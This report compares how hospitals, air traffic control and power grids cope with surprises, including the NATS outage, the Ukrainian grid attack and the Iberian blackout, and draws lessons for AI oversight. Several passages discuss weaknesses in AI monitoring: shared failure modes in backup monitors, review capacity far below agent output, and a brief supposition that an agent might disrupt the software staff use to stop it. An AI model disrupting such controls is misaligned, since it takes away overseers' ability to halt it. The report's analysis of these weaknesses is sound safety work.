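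The department ran out of stretchers and put new patients in chairs. Each new critical patient needed a space with the right equipment, so staff had to move whoever was in it at short notice, across an area already hard to walk through. Eventually they treated only life-threatening illness. Staff later called this "free fall", because they no longer knew how many patients they had or what was wrong with them. By about 22:00, they again knew which patients they had and where each one was, and had at least a vague idea of each patient's problem.

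They recovered by temporarily giving up part of their job to do the most important part. Such decisions are hard to make on time. Nemeth and colleagues observe that hospitals are reluctant to reorganise completely unless an unmistakable outside event prompts them, but here patients kept arriving one at a time. A gradual rise in AI incidents could delay a response for the same reason.

An adaptation can stop providing spare capacity once it becomes routine. Staff had begun treating patients in the hallway several years earlier to cope with unusual crowding. By the time of this episode this was normal practice, so the hallway gave them no extra room on a bad evening. Using it had also made a permanent shortage of beds easier to tolerate, which reduced the pressure to fix it.

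The department knew of no patient harmed, but one crowded evening is unlikely to reveal harm unless it is dramatic. *The impact of intensive care strain on patients' outcomes* (2025) notes that strain on intensive care units is associated with higher mortality. Long surges also exhaust staff. A department that gets through one by working double shifts and recalling people who have just been on call needs days to return to normal, according to Nemeth and colleagues. In Taiwan, the overload lasted five hours at most, and Chuang and colleagues warn that a longer one might have driven clinicians to leave.

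### Beds in reserve

Intensive care staff try to avoid losing control by knowing in advance where the next bed will come from, a practice Richard Cook studied in "Being bumpable". One member of staff, the "bedmeister", keeps track of "bumpable" patients, who could safely move to a less intensive unit if somebody sicker arrived. A full unit still has some capacity for manoeuvre as long as the bedmeister's list is right and the other units have room. In *Colliding Dilemmas*, Stephens, Woods and colleagues count this tracking as one of the bedmeister's critical functions. It takes few resources, because somebody has to keep thinking about the next patient but the unit doesn't have to keep beds empty.

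That reserve disappears when every unit is full. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes an operation that was nearly over when the surgical team learned that the recovery room had no space. One patient there was waiting for an intensive care bed. The person in that bed was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was still taken by a man who was ready to go home and waiting for a relative to collect him. The surgical team therefore had to wait for the relative too. The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks.

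Under such pressure, some staff start to hide beds. They say that a free bed is still being cleaned, or they keep a patient who is ready to leave intensive care in their bed until the patient they want it for comes out of surgery. This helps their own unit but leaves other units with fewer beds, which prolongs the shortage and gives everybody more reason to hide beds. It also gives managers false figures for how much room the hospital has left.

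Stephens and colleagues found similar moves between departments. Some intensive care units refused emergency patients until the emergency department had finished their tests, although other research has found that critically ill patients do worse when their transfer to intensive care is delayed. One emergency department responded to delays by moving admitted patients into other units' hallways without permission. Others turned ambulances away, passing the load to neighbouring hospitals. One hospital found a better arrangement, in which the emergency department gave up one of its five treatment areas for patients waiting for beds and the inpatient services supplied the nurses. Both sides gained, but each had to give something up first, and they had to agree to this before the next rush.

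Bumpable patients and hidden beds are both reserves that depend on somebody's local knowledge. The main difference is that bumpable patients are known to colleagues, who can plan around them. If teams at an AI company exaggerated their workloads to keep reviewers to themselves, those reviewers would be like hidden beds, and managers would find out how many were free only during an incident.

### A check from Manchester

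On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. The nearby children's hospital received 22 injured children and five parents. One child died in the emergency department. *Paediatric mass casualty response through the lens of Functional Resonance Analytical Methodology* (MacKinnon, Slater and colleagues, 2024) maps the tasks staff carried out and how each depended on the others. It draws on interviews with about a fifth of the staff who worked that night in the main departments, held in the week after the attack. It also uses longer interviews with six people, the hospital's plan and the hospital's recorded times.

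The map included an important role that the plan did not. A senior surgeon had taken the initiative to stay on the floor, monitor care and anticipate what patients would need next. The hospital and others in its group have since added this "surgical commander" to their major incident plan. Similarly, in Taiwan, people with enough standing and a good view of events took on roles that nobody had assigned. Adding the surgeon's role to the plan also turned an adaptation into robustness, since the next surgeon to fill it will be following a plan.

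Other findings from Manchester show the limits of improvisation. The hospital had one CT scanner, and most seriously injured children needed it. If more than three of them had arrived at once, doctors would have had to decide partway through treatment whom to scan first. Good judgement could have improved the order, but the hospital would still have had only one scanner. Staff also had no word from the scene, so they could not estimate how many children were coming. The researchers had times for three operations, which took more than two hours on average instead of the one hour they had allowed. A second anaesthetist now keeps track of time in theatre.

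### How much the evidence can bear

Most of this evidence comes from people describing, after the event, a response they took part in that went fairly well. The Manchester interviewers asked staff how they had overcome the challenges they faced, which assumes that they had overcome them. The researcher who conducted all the interviews also worked at the hospital. Wears and Webb's study of a hospital failure is stronger in that it draws partly on notes made at the time, but it covers only one hospital. Staff who performed badly, or hospitals that declined to take part, might have given different accounts.

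Interviews may also overstate the dramatic improvisations and miss the small habits that made them possible. Woods and Hollnagel warn that what practitioners say they do usually differs significantly from what observers see them do. Many adaptations become so routine that the people who make them no longer find them worth mentioning. In *Dynamics of How Adaptive Practices Bring Resilience to Emergency Departments*, Morrison avoided some of this by watching resident doctors at work as several acute patients arrived together, and found that they improvised regularly. That is good evidence that improvisation is common, but it doesn't show how much it helps.

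Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resource Expansion*, interviewed 25 experts in China and modelled a hospital surge as 24 connected tasks. When they halved the performance of the most connected tasks, the hospital's overall capacity fell by between 17% and 24%, depending on the scenario. They conclude that extra beds and staff are not enough unless the work is well coordinated. Their conclusion is plausible and agrees with the cases, but experts supplied the connections between the tasks, so the result partly reflects what they already believed. A stronger test would compare hospitals that faced similar surges with different amounts of slack and different freedom to improvise. The Formosa explosion came close to such a test by sending patients to 36 hospitals on one night, but the detailed study covers only four of them.

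## How does air traffic control stay safe when its own systems fail?

When its own systems fail, air traffic control stays safe mainly by handling fewer aircraft. Controllers can keep aircraft on the ground until they are ready for them, whereas a hospital has to deal with most of the patients who turn up. Controllers can also hold aircraft on the ground before anybody knows what has gone wrong.

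Keeping flights safe during a failure can severely disrupt passengers and airlines. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year for UK flights, a computer system failed at NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the UK. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates NATS, estimates that the failure disrupted more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 of them had their flights cancelled, and another 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours. The total cost was probably between £75 million and £100 million. But NATS reviewed its radar data and safety reports for the day and found no safety incident caused by the failure.

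### One flight plan and two copies of the same software

The CAA appointed an independent panel and published its findings in *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). Airlines file a flight plan for each journey. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, converts the plan to a standard format, adds extra waypoints (named points along the route) and sends it to the countries concerned. In the UK, a NATS program works out which part of the route crosses UK airspace and sends that part to the controllers' workstations.

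At 08:32, the program received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, then looked for the point where it would leave. It could accept an exit point only if the airline's original plan included it, so it rejected the first two candidates, which Eurocontrol had added. The next candidate was Deauville in France, coded DVL. The original plan included DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the program calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it.

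The program then disconnected itself, as designed, to keep false data away from controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan in the same way and disconnected itself too. All this took about 20 seconds.

The main system and the backup had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but they ran the same software. A second copy protects well against random faults in one machine. Suppose each machine breaks down on one day in 1,000, independently of the other. Both will break down on the same day only about once in a million days. But if the software cannot handle a certain flight plan, and such a plan arrives on one day in 1,000, both machines will fail on that day. An AI developer that kept a second copy of its monitor in reserve would have the same problem with any behaviour that the first copy could not handle.

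Duplicate waypoint codes were a known danger. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, and NATS's design document had covered duplicates. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that part when it wrote the software. Nobody noticed the gap because it mattered only for a rare combination of route and waypoints, which had not come up in over 15 million flight plans.

NATS argued that shutting down was the safest response, because the software could not tell whether one plan was faulty or many. The panel thought the system should have set the plan aside and carried on. Tests in June 2024 strengthened the panel's case by showing that the original 2018 software would have sent this plan to staff for manual handling and continued with the rest. Nobody at NATS had known that this check existed, and the supplier's 2021 rewrite left it out.

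### Cutting traffic to match

With both systems down, staff had to enter flight data by hand. The software normally processed 700 to 800 plans an hour at busy times, but staff at the seven terminals in NATS's control centre at Swanwick, in southern England, could manage about 60.

They had some time, because the controllers' system always stored data for the next four hours of flights. But this data became less accurate as aircraft changed their routes, speeds and departure times. A controller might then hear from an aircraft whose data was not on the screen, and have to enter its details while keeping all the others apart.

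At 10:00, the supervisors agreed to limit traffic in steps if the engineers did not fix the fault soon. Eurocontrol applied the limits by giving flights later take-off times.

| Time | What happened | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Automatic processing stops | No special limit |
| 11:00 | First limit takes effect | 360 |
| 12:30 | Second limit; stored data runs out two minutes later | 60 |
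| 13:00 | Third limit | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 15:24 | NATS starts to ease the limits | Rising |
| 18:03 | NATS lifts the last limit | No special limit |

The first limit was about 75% of expected demand. The limits applied only to departures from Europe and neighbouring regions, so they could not hold back flights from elsewhere or aircraft already in the air. Staff had to type in data for those aircraft too, so the last limit was only half of what they could enter.

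Staff still used their judgement within these limits. They compared the aircraft ready to leave with controllers' current workload and let 365 extra flights depart. By NATS's count, about three-quarters of the day's planned flights operated.

The first two traffic limits took effect before the engineers had found the fault. Supervisors based them on how much data staff could enter, which they could see without knowing the cause. Cutting traffic is especially useful in a surprise because people can usually tell how much work they can still handle before they can explain what has happened.

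Staff disagreed about how much time the four hours of stored data gave them. Some expected to limit traffic only towards the end of that period, while those in the operations room knew they would need to do so much earlier. NATS told the panel that storing more data would hardly help, because after about two hours staff would have too many changes to enter by hand.

Traffic also recovered more slowly than the computers. Airlines had cancelled flights without knowing when the limits would end, and many aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. At 20:30, more than two hours after the last limit ended, Gatwick expected four arrivals an hour instead of about 20. Some smaller airports had first heard of the failure from BBC News. Airlines wanted earlier warnings, even of faults that might never affect flights, but NATS worried that such warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented.

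### Why the repair took so long

The engineers needed almost four and a half hours to isolate the flight plan. Once they called the supplier, it took about 20 minutes.

The system that delivered messages to the failed program still had the Los Angeles plan at the front of a queue, so whenever anyone reconnected the program, the plan went through again and shut it down. Staff had created another queue to hold back new messages and mistakenly believed that no data was getting through, so they ruled out a single flight plan as the cause and looked for a more complicated fault. Both systems were working as designed. NATS's engineers knew each one well, but the supplier had built both and understood how they interacted.

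NATS's procedures also brought in expertise slowly. The engineers on site each covered 50 to 60 systems. The specialist for the failed system was on call at home, because NATS planned its engineers' shifts around maintenance work and there was none that day. The specialist helped remotely at first, then took about an hour and a half to reach Swanwick, arriving at 11:47. NATS contacted its design expert at 11:53, more than three hours after the failure, and the specialist spent the next 35 minutes trying unsuccessfully to restart the equipment. The design expert called the supplier at 12:39. Nobody was in overall charge of the incident, so nobody was responsible for asking whether to skip a step in the escalation procedure. NATS listed its staff's use of that procedure among the day's successes, while the CAA panel listed it among the causes of delay. Both were right, because the staff followed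 the procedure but it was too slow for this fault.

NATS estimated that handling 80% of the normal load by hand would require about 200 extra people for the busiest seven months, cost £10.75 million a year, and lead to more errors. Keeping specialists on site at all times would require 102 more engineers and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million. The panel accepted that neither was justified in full, but it wanted specialists on site in busy periods. That seems the better use of money, because engineers can help with faults that nobody has predicted, while extra typists help only when this one program fails.

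### An order nobody had rehearsed

On 11 September 2001, American controllers had to land about 4,500 aircraft without a practised procedure for doing so. At 9:42 a.m., staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) command centre learned from television that an aircraft had struck the Pentagon. Shortly afterwards Ben Sliney, the centre's national operations manager, told all FAA facilities to have every aircraft land at the nearest airport, an order nobody had given before. All the aircraft that received the instruction landed safely, in under three hours.

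The existing plan for hijackings was little help. It assumed that the pilot would alert a controller by radio or with a special code, and that the news would then pass up through the FAA to a coordinator at headquarters, who would ask the military for an escort. Controllers, FAA managers and the military had last dealt with a hijacking together in 1993, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*. Sliney's order did not depend on any of this. It came after three hijacked aircraft had hit buildings and shortly before the fourth crashed, but it removed the risk that another aircraft in the air would become a weapon.

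The order was new, but most of the work was familiar, since controllers guide aircraft to runways every day and pilots know how to divert to another airport. People had to improvise to handle the scale, including deciding where to put so many aircraft at once. The order was also easy to understand, and controllers could start to carry it out without knowing who the attackers were or how many aircraft they had taken. This is an encouraging example of adaptive capacity, but it is a single case, and it depended on one manager who had the authority to act and was willing to use it.

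### Adjustments on ordinary days

Controllers and engineers also adapt on ordinary days. NATS runs about 270 systems and deals with unexpected faults daily. Between January and October 2023, only two of these faults delayed flights.

Conventional safety assessments can miss this work because they concentrate on how equipment might fail. Resilience engineers want assessors to also study how controllers actually do their jobs, including the cues they rely on and the compromises they make. Eurocontrol and SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, have worked on guidance for this, partly to stop new tools from removing something that controllers depend on to cope. For instance, a tool that automatically spaces out arriving aircraft might work well but leave controllers with less practice at doing it themselves. The approach is sensible, but there is little evidence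 yet that such assessments lead to fewer or milder failures.

The UK case suggests that assessors should also ask how much traffic a fallback can handle. The CAA had audited neither the 2018 software nor the 2021 rewrite, because it thought neither posed much risk to safety. It was right about safety, but relying on a fallback that could process less than a tenth of normal traffic was bound to cause major disruption. The panel recommended that the CAA give more weight to potential disruption when choosing which systems to audit.

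British aviation has since practised for such events, with a first industry-wide exercise in February 2025 and others planned every year, according to the CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review* (2025). The CAA's *Addendum* (2026) reports that by June 2026 all 34 of the panel's recommendations were complete or part of continuing work. But a recommendation can be completed without any change to the systems themselves. The one on backups, for example, was only for NATS to review its policy on using different software, so completing it does not mean that the backup now runs a different program.

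On 30 July 2025, another fault at Swanwick lasted 20 minutes. NATS again limited traffic, and airlines cancelled more than 150 flights, as International Airport Review's *Second major air traffic control technical outage in two years* reports. The CAA's chief executive credited NATS's response with preventing a repeat of 2023. The response may have helped, but a 20-minute fault is much easier to contain than a six-hour one.

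### The American grounding of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped all departures from US airports after communications problems at several control centres. The problems began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, which describes the stop as a precaution. It lasted about five hours (CBS News, *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). It was only the second nationwide stop since September 2001 (PBS News, *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover*, 2026). The other was in January 2023, when a system that sends notices to pilots failed.

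Here too, officials stopped traffic before they had worked out the cause. That evening, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed old, overloaded technology and asked Congress for billions of dollars to replace it, according to ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026). Four days after the failure, *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026) reported that a newly installed router at a remote site had overwhelmed the network. The FAA halted further installations.

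These explanations are compatible, because an old network may be unable to contain a fault in a new device. But they make modernisation look less simple than Duffy's appeal suggested, since replacing the network means installing a lot of new equipment. The failure also resembled the one at Swanwick. *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it affected 17 control centres, and having many centres gives little protection against a fault in a network they all use.

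The disruption was again severe. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), though the stop did not cause all of them. Richardson gives a total of nearly 20,000.

### Does an AI developer have an equivalent of the ground?

Controllers can cut traffic with confidence because everyone in aviation agrees that an aircraft parked at an airport is safe, and because they have a practised way to get it there. AI developers can stop things too, and both Anthropic and the AI Security Institute suspended some of their riskiest work in 2026. But that was mostly testing and training, which can wait, and it is harder to stop agents that customers rely on.

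Abruptly stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another could leave both databases incomplete. Stopping it also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending emails or changing passwords. Some agents may be doing protective work, such as repairing security flaws, so switching them off could create a new danger.

Manual fallback would also cover a far smaller share of the work in AI oversight than in air traffic control. NATS's staff could process about 8% of the normal number of flight plans. In the invented example from the start of this report, a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts a week and its reviewers can read 50. If the monitor failed and the company let agents do only as much work as people could check, it would have to cut their work by 99.95%. A smaller cut might not help much, because the number of agents is a poor guide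 to the danger. Halving the number of aircraft makes a controller's job much easier, but a single harmful agent may still be running after a company shuts down half of its agents.

AI developers also differ from NATS in that they have competitors. NATS is the only company that controls civilian en-route traffic over the UK, so its limits apply to every airline that flies through that airspace. If one AI developer restricts its agents, customers can move their work to another developer, possibly one with weaker oversight, which would shift some of the risk instead of removing it.

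A developer could still borrow part of the method by defining a safe state for each kind of work in advance. An agent that edits files might finish its current step and then lose permission to change anything, while an agent that repairs security flaws might continue with a person approving each repair. The developer would also need to decide who can order the switch to a safe state, and practise the switch often enough to learn how long it takes and what it breaks. These preparations would work best for work the developer already understands. If an agent did something nobody expected, staff might have to choose whether to stop it or let it continue, without knowing which was safer.

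## How do power grid operators handle conditions nobody planned for?

Power grid operators handle unplanned conditions by finding new ways to match supply to demand. If they can't, they cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. They have much less time than air traffic controllers, because supply has to match demand from second to second. A blackout is also harder to undo than grounding flights, since most power stations need outside electricity to start up.

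### Inside California's control room

From 2001 to 2006, Emory Roe and Paul Schulman studied the control room of the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid. California had recently broken up its electricity industry. In *High Reliability and the Management of Critical Infrastructures*, Schulman, Roe and colleagues (2004) asked how organisations with competing goals could supply reliable power when none of them was in command.

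Operators handled surprises partly by changing how they worked as conditions changed. *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure* (2017) describes four modes of working, which depend on how volatile the grid is and how many options the operators have, such as starting a reserve generator or sending power by another route.

| | Many options | Few options |
|---|---|---|
| Stable grid | "Just in case": operators explore options they may never need | "Just this way": operators impose one emergency plan on everybody |
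| Volatile grid | "Just in time": operators invent and combine options as events unfold | "Just for now": operators make quick fixes at high risk |

Suppose the grid is calm on the morning of a hot day, and the operators in this control room line up extra generators just in case. At noon a wildfire shuts a major line and demand starts to swing, so they work just in time, combining their reserves in ways no procedure lists. By late afternoon the reserves are in use, and the operators meet each new fault with a quick fix that may use up what they need for the next one. They don't want to stay in this "just for now" mode.

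If grid operators can't find more options, they can still make the grid less volatile by ordering every company to follow one plan, which may include cutting power to neighbourhoods in turn. Like the flight limits at Swanwick, this works before anybody knows what has gone wrong, but it harms the people who lose power.

California's grid operators had to handle conditions nobody had planned for during the state's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001. In *Systems that Should Have Failed*, de Bruijne and van Eeten count eight days with rolling blackouts, totaling 27 hours. The lost electricity would have supplied the state's homes for no more than an hour. The researchers credit experienced operators who improvised and struck informal deals with other companies, and recommend training operators to know when not to follow a procedure.

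However, according to the same study, overloads on high-voltage lines and violations of operating limits increased, and the industry gradually redefined its reliability standards to fit the new conditions. Operators were therefore preventing blackouts partly by running the grid closer to failure. Counting only blackouts would have missed this, just as counting answered alerts can hide how few reviewers were available.

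Grid operators reach the lowest point of a crisis when they run out of options, according to *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure*. This may happen before the power goes off, which is the lowest point for the public, so operators may already be recovering when the lights go out. Leaders who arrive then with a simple account of the problem can get in the way. After the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, a director at the local power company explained its quick recovery by saying that "mainly we supervisors just stayed the hell out of the way."

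A manager could therefore track how many workable responses the operators have left. This is close to Woods's capacity for manoeuvre, which Moerman and colleagues thought nobody could yet measure. The control-room research partly solves this problem, because control rooms routinely record what operators did and what followed, and researchers have built indicators from those records. But the paper's main advice to leaders during a crisis is to ask the operators.

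### What new software took away

The same control room later lost some of its options to automation. In 2004, it adopted software that chose the cheapest mix of generation every five minutes, with the stated aim of reducing the need for operators' judgement. Schulman (2015) describes the results in *Transitioning to Autonomy*. Some early mistakes were obvious, such as an instruction to supply 5 million megawatts, roughly 100 times the state's peak demand. Later errors were harder to spot, and operators could no longer follow the reasoning behind some instructions. They coped by entering skewed demand forecasts to get sensible instructions from the software. Its engineers then used these workarounds to tune it.

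A second project automated a market where companies trade electricity a day ahead, with about 3,000 pricing points. The new market started all at once instead of in stages, so operators could not easily return to the old system. One operator complained that the new market "squeezes every megawatt out of the system" and left only the reserves to draw on.

Schulman concludes that automation improves reliability when a task has few variables, must be done very quickly and varies little, but adds risk when predicting how the system will behave takes experience. The rule is sensible, but the evidence is largely operators' complaints about new software, and most new software frustrates its users at first. Schulman's slides don't compare blackouts before and after automation.

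### Closing the breakers by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, a cyberattack on three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies cut power to about 225,000 customers. CyOTE (2025), a US programme on the security of industrial equipment, reports that the attackers opened circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect parts of a grid, at more than 50 substations. According to E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), these were the first publicly acknowledged power cuts caused by a cyberattack.

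The companies restored power within one to six hours. As OT Security Notes' *Ukraine Power Grid* (2026) explains, staff travelled to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which the design of the grid still allowed. They could do this before repairing the computers or understanding what the attackers had done to them. The computer systems took months to recover fully, and Hunton's *NERC report highlights lessons learned from Ukraine electric utility cyber attack* notes that the companies operated under constraints for a long time after power returned.

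The hospital that lost its computers found that some of its reserves depended on the system they were meant to replace. A breaker with a handle avoids this problem, but somebody has to be near enough to use it. If 10 crews have to visit 50 substations and each visit takes an hour, including the drive, they finish in 5 hours. If the company had come to rely on remote control and kept only 2 crews, they would need 25 hours.

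A more automated grid could thus have lost its ability to recover quickly without anybody deciding to remove it. Managers might have cut crews who seemed to have little to do, or bought breakers that only a computer could operate. Staff might have forgotten which breakers to close first. Alderson describes the extreme case, in which software has replaced the people who used a model's results and the people who built the model have left. Nobody can then adapt to a fundamental surprise, and the best possible outcome is that the system shuts itself down safely.

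Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, suggest dividing the work between software and people. Software would balance the grid from one millisecond to the next, because people are too slow. A person would have to approve each step in restoring service, and people would set the goals and limits in a crisis. The Ukrainian case suggests that approval alone is too weak a safeguard, because a supervisor who can approve a restart but can't close a breaker without the software has fewer options than the Ukrainian crews had. An AI company is in a similar position if its staff can stop an agent only through software that the agent may have disrupted.

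Automation is still useful, because remote control helps utilities fix ordinary faults quickly, and these are far more common than attacks. A utility can use remote control and keep its manual controls, as long as it keeps paying for crews to operate them. The Ukrainian case was also a fairly easy test of manual recovery, because the damage was limited to local distribution networks, and attackers who expected crews to arrive might have tried to stop them.

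### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 happened too quickly for operators to send anyone out. Voltage in Spain began to rise out of control at 12:32, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. The collapse took about 90 seconds, as Digital Substation reports, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire load, about 31,500 megawatts combined.

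Almost eleven months later, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel. The panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and power stations that reduced output quickly or disconnected.

Voltage is a kind of electrical pressure, and too much of it damages equipment. Power stations can help hold it down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth on the grid without doing useful work. They also have protective devices that disconnect them when the voltage gets too high. When a station that was holding the voltage down disconnects, the voltage rises for all the others.

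For example, four stations on a 400-kilovolt grid might each lower the voltage by 2 kilovolts while connected. Their protective devices disconnect them at 435, 437, 439 and 441 kilovolts. At 434, all four keep running. If the voltage rises to 435, the first station disconnects, which raises the voltage to 437. The second then disconnects, which raises it to 439, and so on until all four are disconnected and the voltage reaches 443. A rise of 1 kilovolt therefore disconnects every station, although each device worked as designed.

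Something similar happened in Spain, on a much larger and messier scale. Small solar installations added to the problem. Manufacturers' data showed that many of their inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, had switched off because of high voltage. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* notes that small installations can be sensitive to high voltage even when the voltage on the main transmission lines is acceptable.

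The grid's last automatic defence, designed for power shortages, also operated. When too much generation disconnects, it cuts off blocks of customers so that demand falls to match supply. This works well against a simple shortage, but it does not reduce excess voltage and can add to it, because lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltage.

Other equipment fell short of what operators expected from it. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives an example from central and south-west Spain, where the reactive power provided differed from the amount requested. Better compliance might have prevented the collapse, so the blackout was partly a failure of ordinary robustness.

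Operators had their best chance to adapt before 12:32. The voltage had been more variable since about 09:00, and there were two periods of oscillation before the final rise. Operators calmed the oscillations partly by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, but these measures also raised the voltage, which left less room to handle the next problem. In Roe and Schulman's terms, the operators' crisis may have begun before any customer lost power.

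Restarting the grid was slower and required more work from people. Lines from France and Morocco brought power back to the edges of Spain, while hydroelectric stations that can start without outside electricity powered small separate sections of the grid, called islands, elsewhere. Operators reconnected customers a block at a time to keep demand from far exceeding supply, and joined the islands once their currents were synchronized. Two Portuguese power stations failed to start at first and did not start until later in the afternoon. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

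The restart relied mostly on robustness, because European rules require grid operators to have restoration plans. The plans were useful that day because they didn't depend on the cause of the blackout, so operators could restore the grid months before the panel explained the collapse.

PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) quotes ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, as saying that the problem was voltage control, not renewables. Many people had reached a simpler explanation much sooner, that Spain relied too heavily on renewable energy. Solar power can't be fully ruled out as a cause because of how small solar inverters behaved, but engineers can change the settings and rules involved. Engineers already understood that high voltage can disconnect generators, so the blackout was closer to a situational surprise than a fundamental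 one, but it still moved too fast for anyone to stop.

### Can preventing small blackouts cause large ones?

In the early 2000s, Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and colleagues found in computer simulations that preventing the small failures that might start a cascade can sometimes make large blackouts more frequent.

The model simulates a power grid on two timescales. Each day, some lines may fail at random, and the power they carried moves to other lines, which may overload and fail in turn. Over years, demand grows, and engineers strengthen the lines that failed in past blackouts. Rising demand brings the grid closer to its limits while the upgrades add capacity, so the grid settles near the point where a single failure can spread a long way.

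The researchers then let simulated operators successfully handle a few overloaded lines at a time, but not many at once. Small blackouts became rarer, but large ones became more common in some runs because the grid was carrying more power with less spare capacity when the operators met a problem they could not contain.

An operator who skilfully avoids a small blackout can also remove the owner's reason to add capacity, so the spare margin shrinks as demand grows. Suppose a group of lines runs at 80% of capacity and demand grows by 2% a year. After ten years, the lines run at about 98%. If a small blackout in the fifth year had persuaded the owner to add 20% more capacity, they would run at about 81%.

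Some power engineers doubted, with good reason, that real grids behave like this. Utilities forecast demand, test their plans against the loss of major equipment, and study near misses, rather than waiting for a blackout before they build. The more they do this, the weaker the link becomes between preventing small blackouts and losing spare capacity. The model also uses a common simplification that leaves out voltage, so it could not have produced the Iberian cascade.

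The historical record doesn't settle the matter. Very large blackouts are more frequent than a bell curve would predict, which fits both the model and highly optimized tolerance, a theory that traces large failures to deliberate design. Large blackouts are also too rare for anyone to show that a particular safety measure made them more likely.

The result is best read as a warning that preventing small failures can remove both information about weaknesses and the motive to invest in fixing them. This applies to AI oversight too. If a monitor quietly blocks every minor misbehaviour and nobody reads the records, a company may give its agents more freedom because their history looks clean. It can avoid this by treating blocked actions as evidence of a weakness and fixing the cause, much as a utility can strengthen a line that nearly failed. Letting small failures through on purpose would be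 a poor way to find these weaknesses.

### Laying cable through Lower Manhattan

On 11 September 2001, the collapse of 7 World Trade Center destroyed two substations on its lowest floors. They were running at about 75% of their combined capacity of 407 megawatts, according to ENR's *Disaster spawned opportunity to vastly improve utilities in area*. Consolidated Edison, the city's electricity company, could not rebuild them in days, and its first goal was to have power ready for the New York Stock Exchange to reopen on Monday 17 September.

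Technicians improvised by running 36 miles of temporary 13-kilovolt cable around both sides of the site, working round the clock and laying six miles a day. One of the company's chief engineers called the lines "extension cords". The exchange reopened that Monday.

*Factors underlying organizational resilience* (Mendonça and Wallace, 2015) uses this restoration to examine factors that Woods proposed in 2006, including buffering capacity (how much disruption an organisation can absorb), flexibility (its ability to reorganise itself) and margin (how close it is to its limits). The study is based partly on logs, which are a useful check on what people remember years later.

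In New York, the cable routes were new, and so was the idea of supplying a financial district through cables laid around a disaster site. But 13 kilovolts was an ordinary voltage for Manhattan's local network, so the technicians knew the work even though the locations were unfamiliar. They also needed a large amount of suitable cable and spare power in the rest of the network. If the surviving substations had been at full capacity, the 36 miles of cable could not have supplied the stock exchange.

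A company keeps cable for repairs and spare capacity for hot days, and it trains technicians for daily faults. These resources didn't have to be intended for the loss of two substations. They became adaptive capacity because managers were free to use them for something else. Zimmerman similarly links the quick return of the city's services to the flexibility of those services in *Public Infrastructure Service Flexibility for Response and Recovery*.

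Conditions in New York also made it easier to improvise. Consolidated Edison was wealthy and had a clear priority and the support of the whole city, and demand had fallen because much of the area was closed. A small utility with the same skill but less cable might have achieved much less. For an AI developer, the equivalents of cable and spare substations are people who can read an agent's records, computing power to search them, and permission to use both for a purpose no plan mentions.

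## What does an AI safety case promise, and where does it stop?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A developer who writes one for an AI model promises to explain, before the model goes into use, why people should expect it to do no serious harm. The developer names the dangers in advance and argues that something will keep each of them under control, unlike Consolidated Edison's managers, who found an unplanned use for their spare cable. The argument is only as sound as its list of dangers and its assumptions, although a well-made case lets readers see both.

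### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "this agent is safe enough to maintain customer records at this company". Its writers divide that claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for test results or design documents to support it. They also record where and how people will use the system, and what they have assumed without proof.

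*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates the claim and the evidence from the argument that connects them. The argument is the easiest part to leave out. Suppose a developer claims that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, and cites its failure in 50 hacking exercises as evidence. The results support the claim only if the exercises were no harder than a real attack and the model was trying to succeed, and the developer has to argue for both. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published AI safety case template for skipping this step. The template attached evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

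Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the ends of the branches. Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used system of symbols, has separate shapes for claims, evidence, context and assumptions. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this notation, according to figures that Feakins and colleagues cite. A reader can trace any claim down to its evidence and spot a branch that has no evidence. But drawing the tree doesn't improve the evidence, and readers can easily overlook an assumption in a box at the side.

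### From nuclear power to AI

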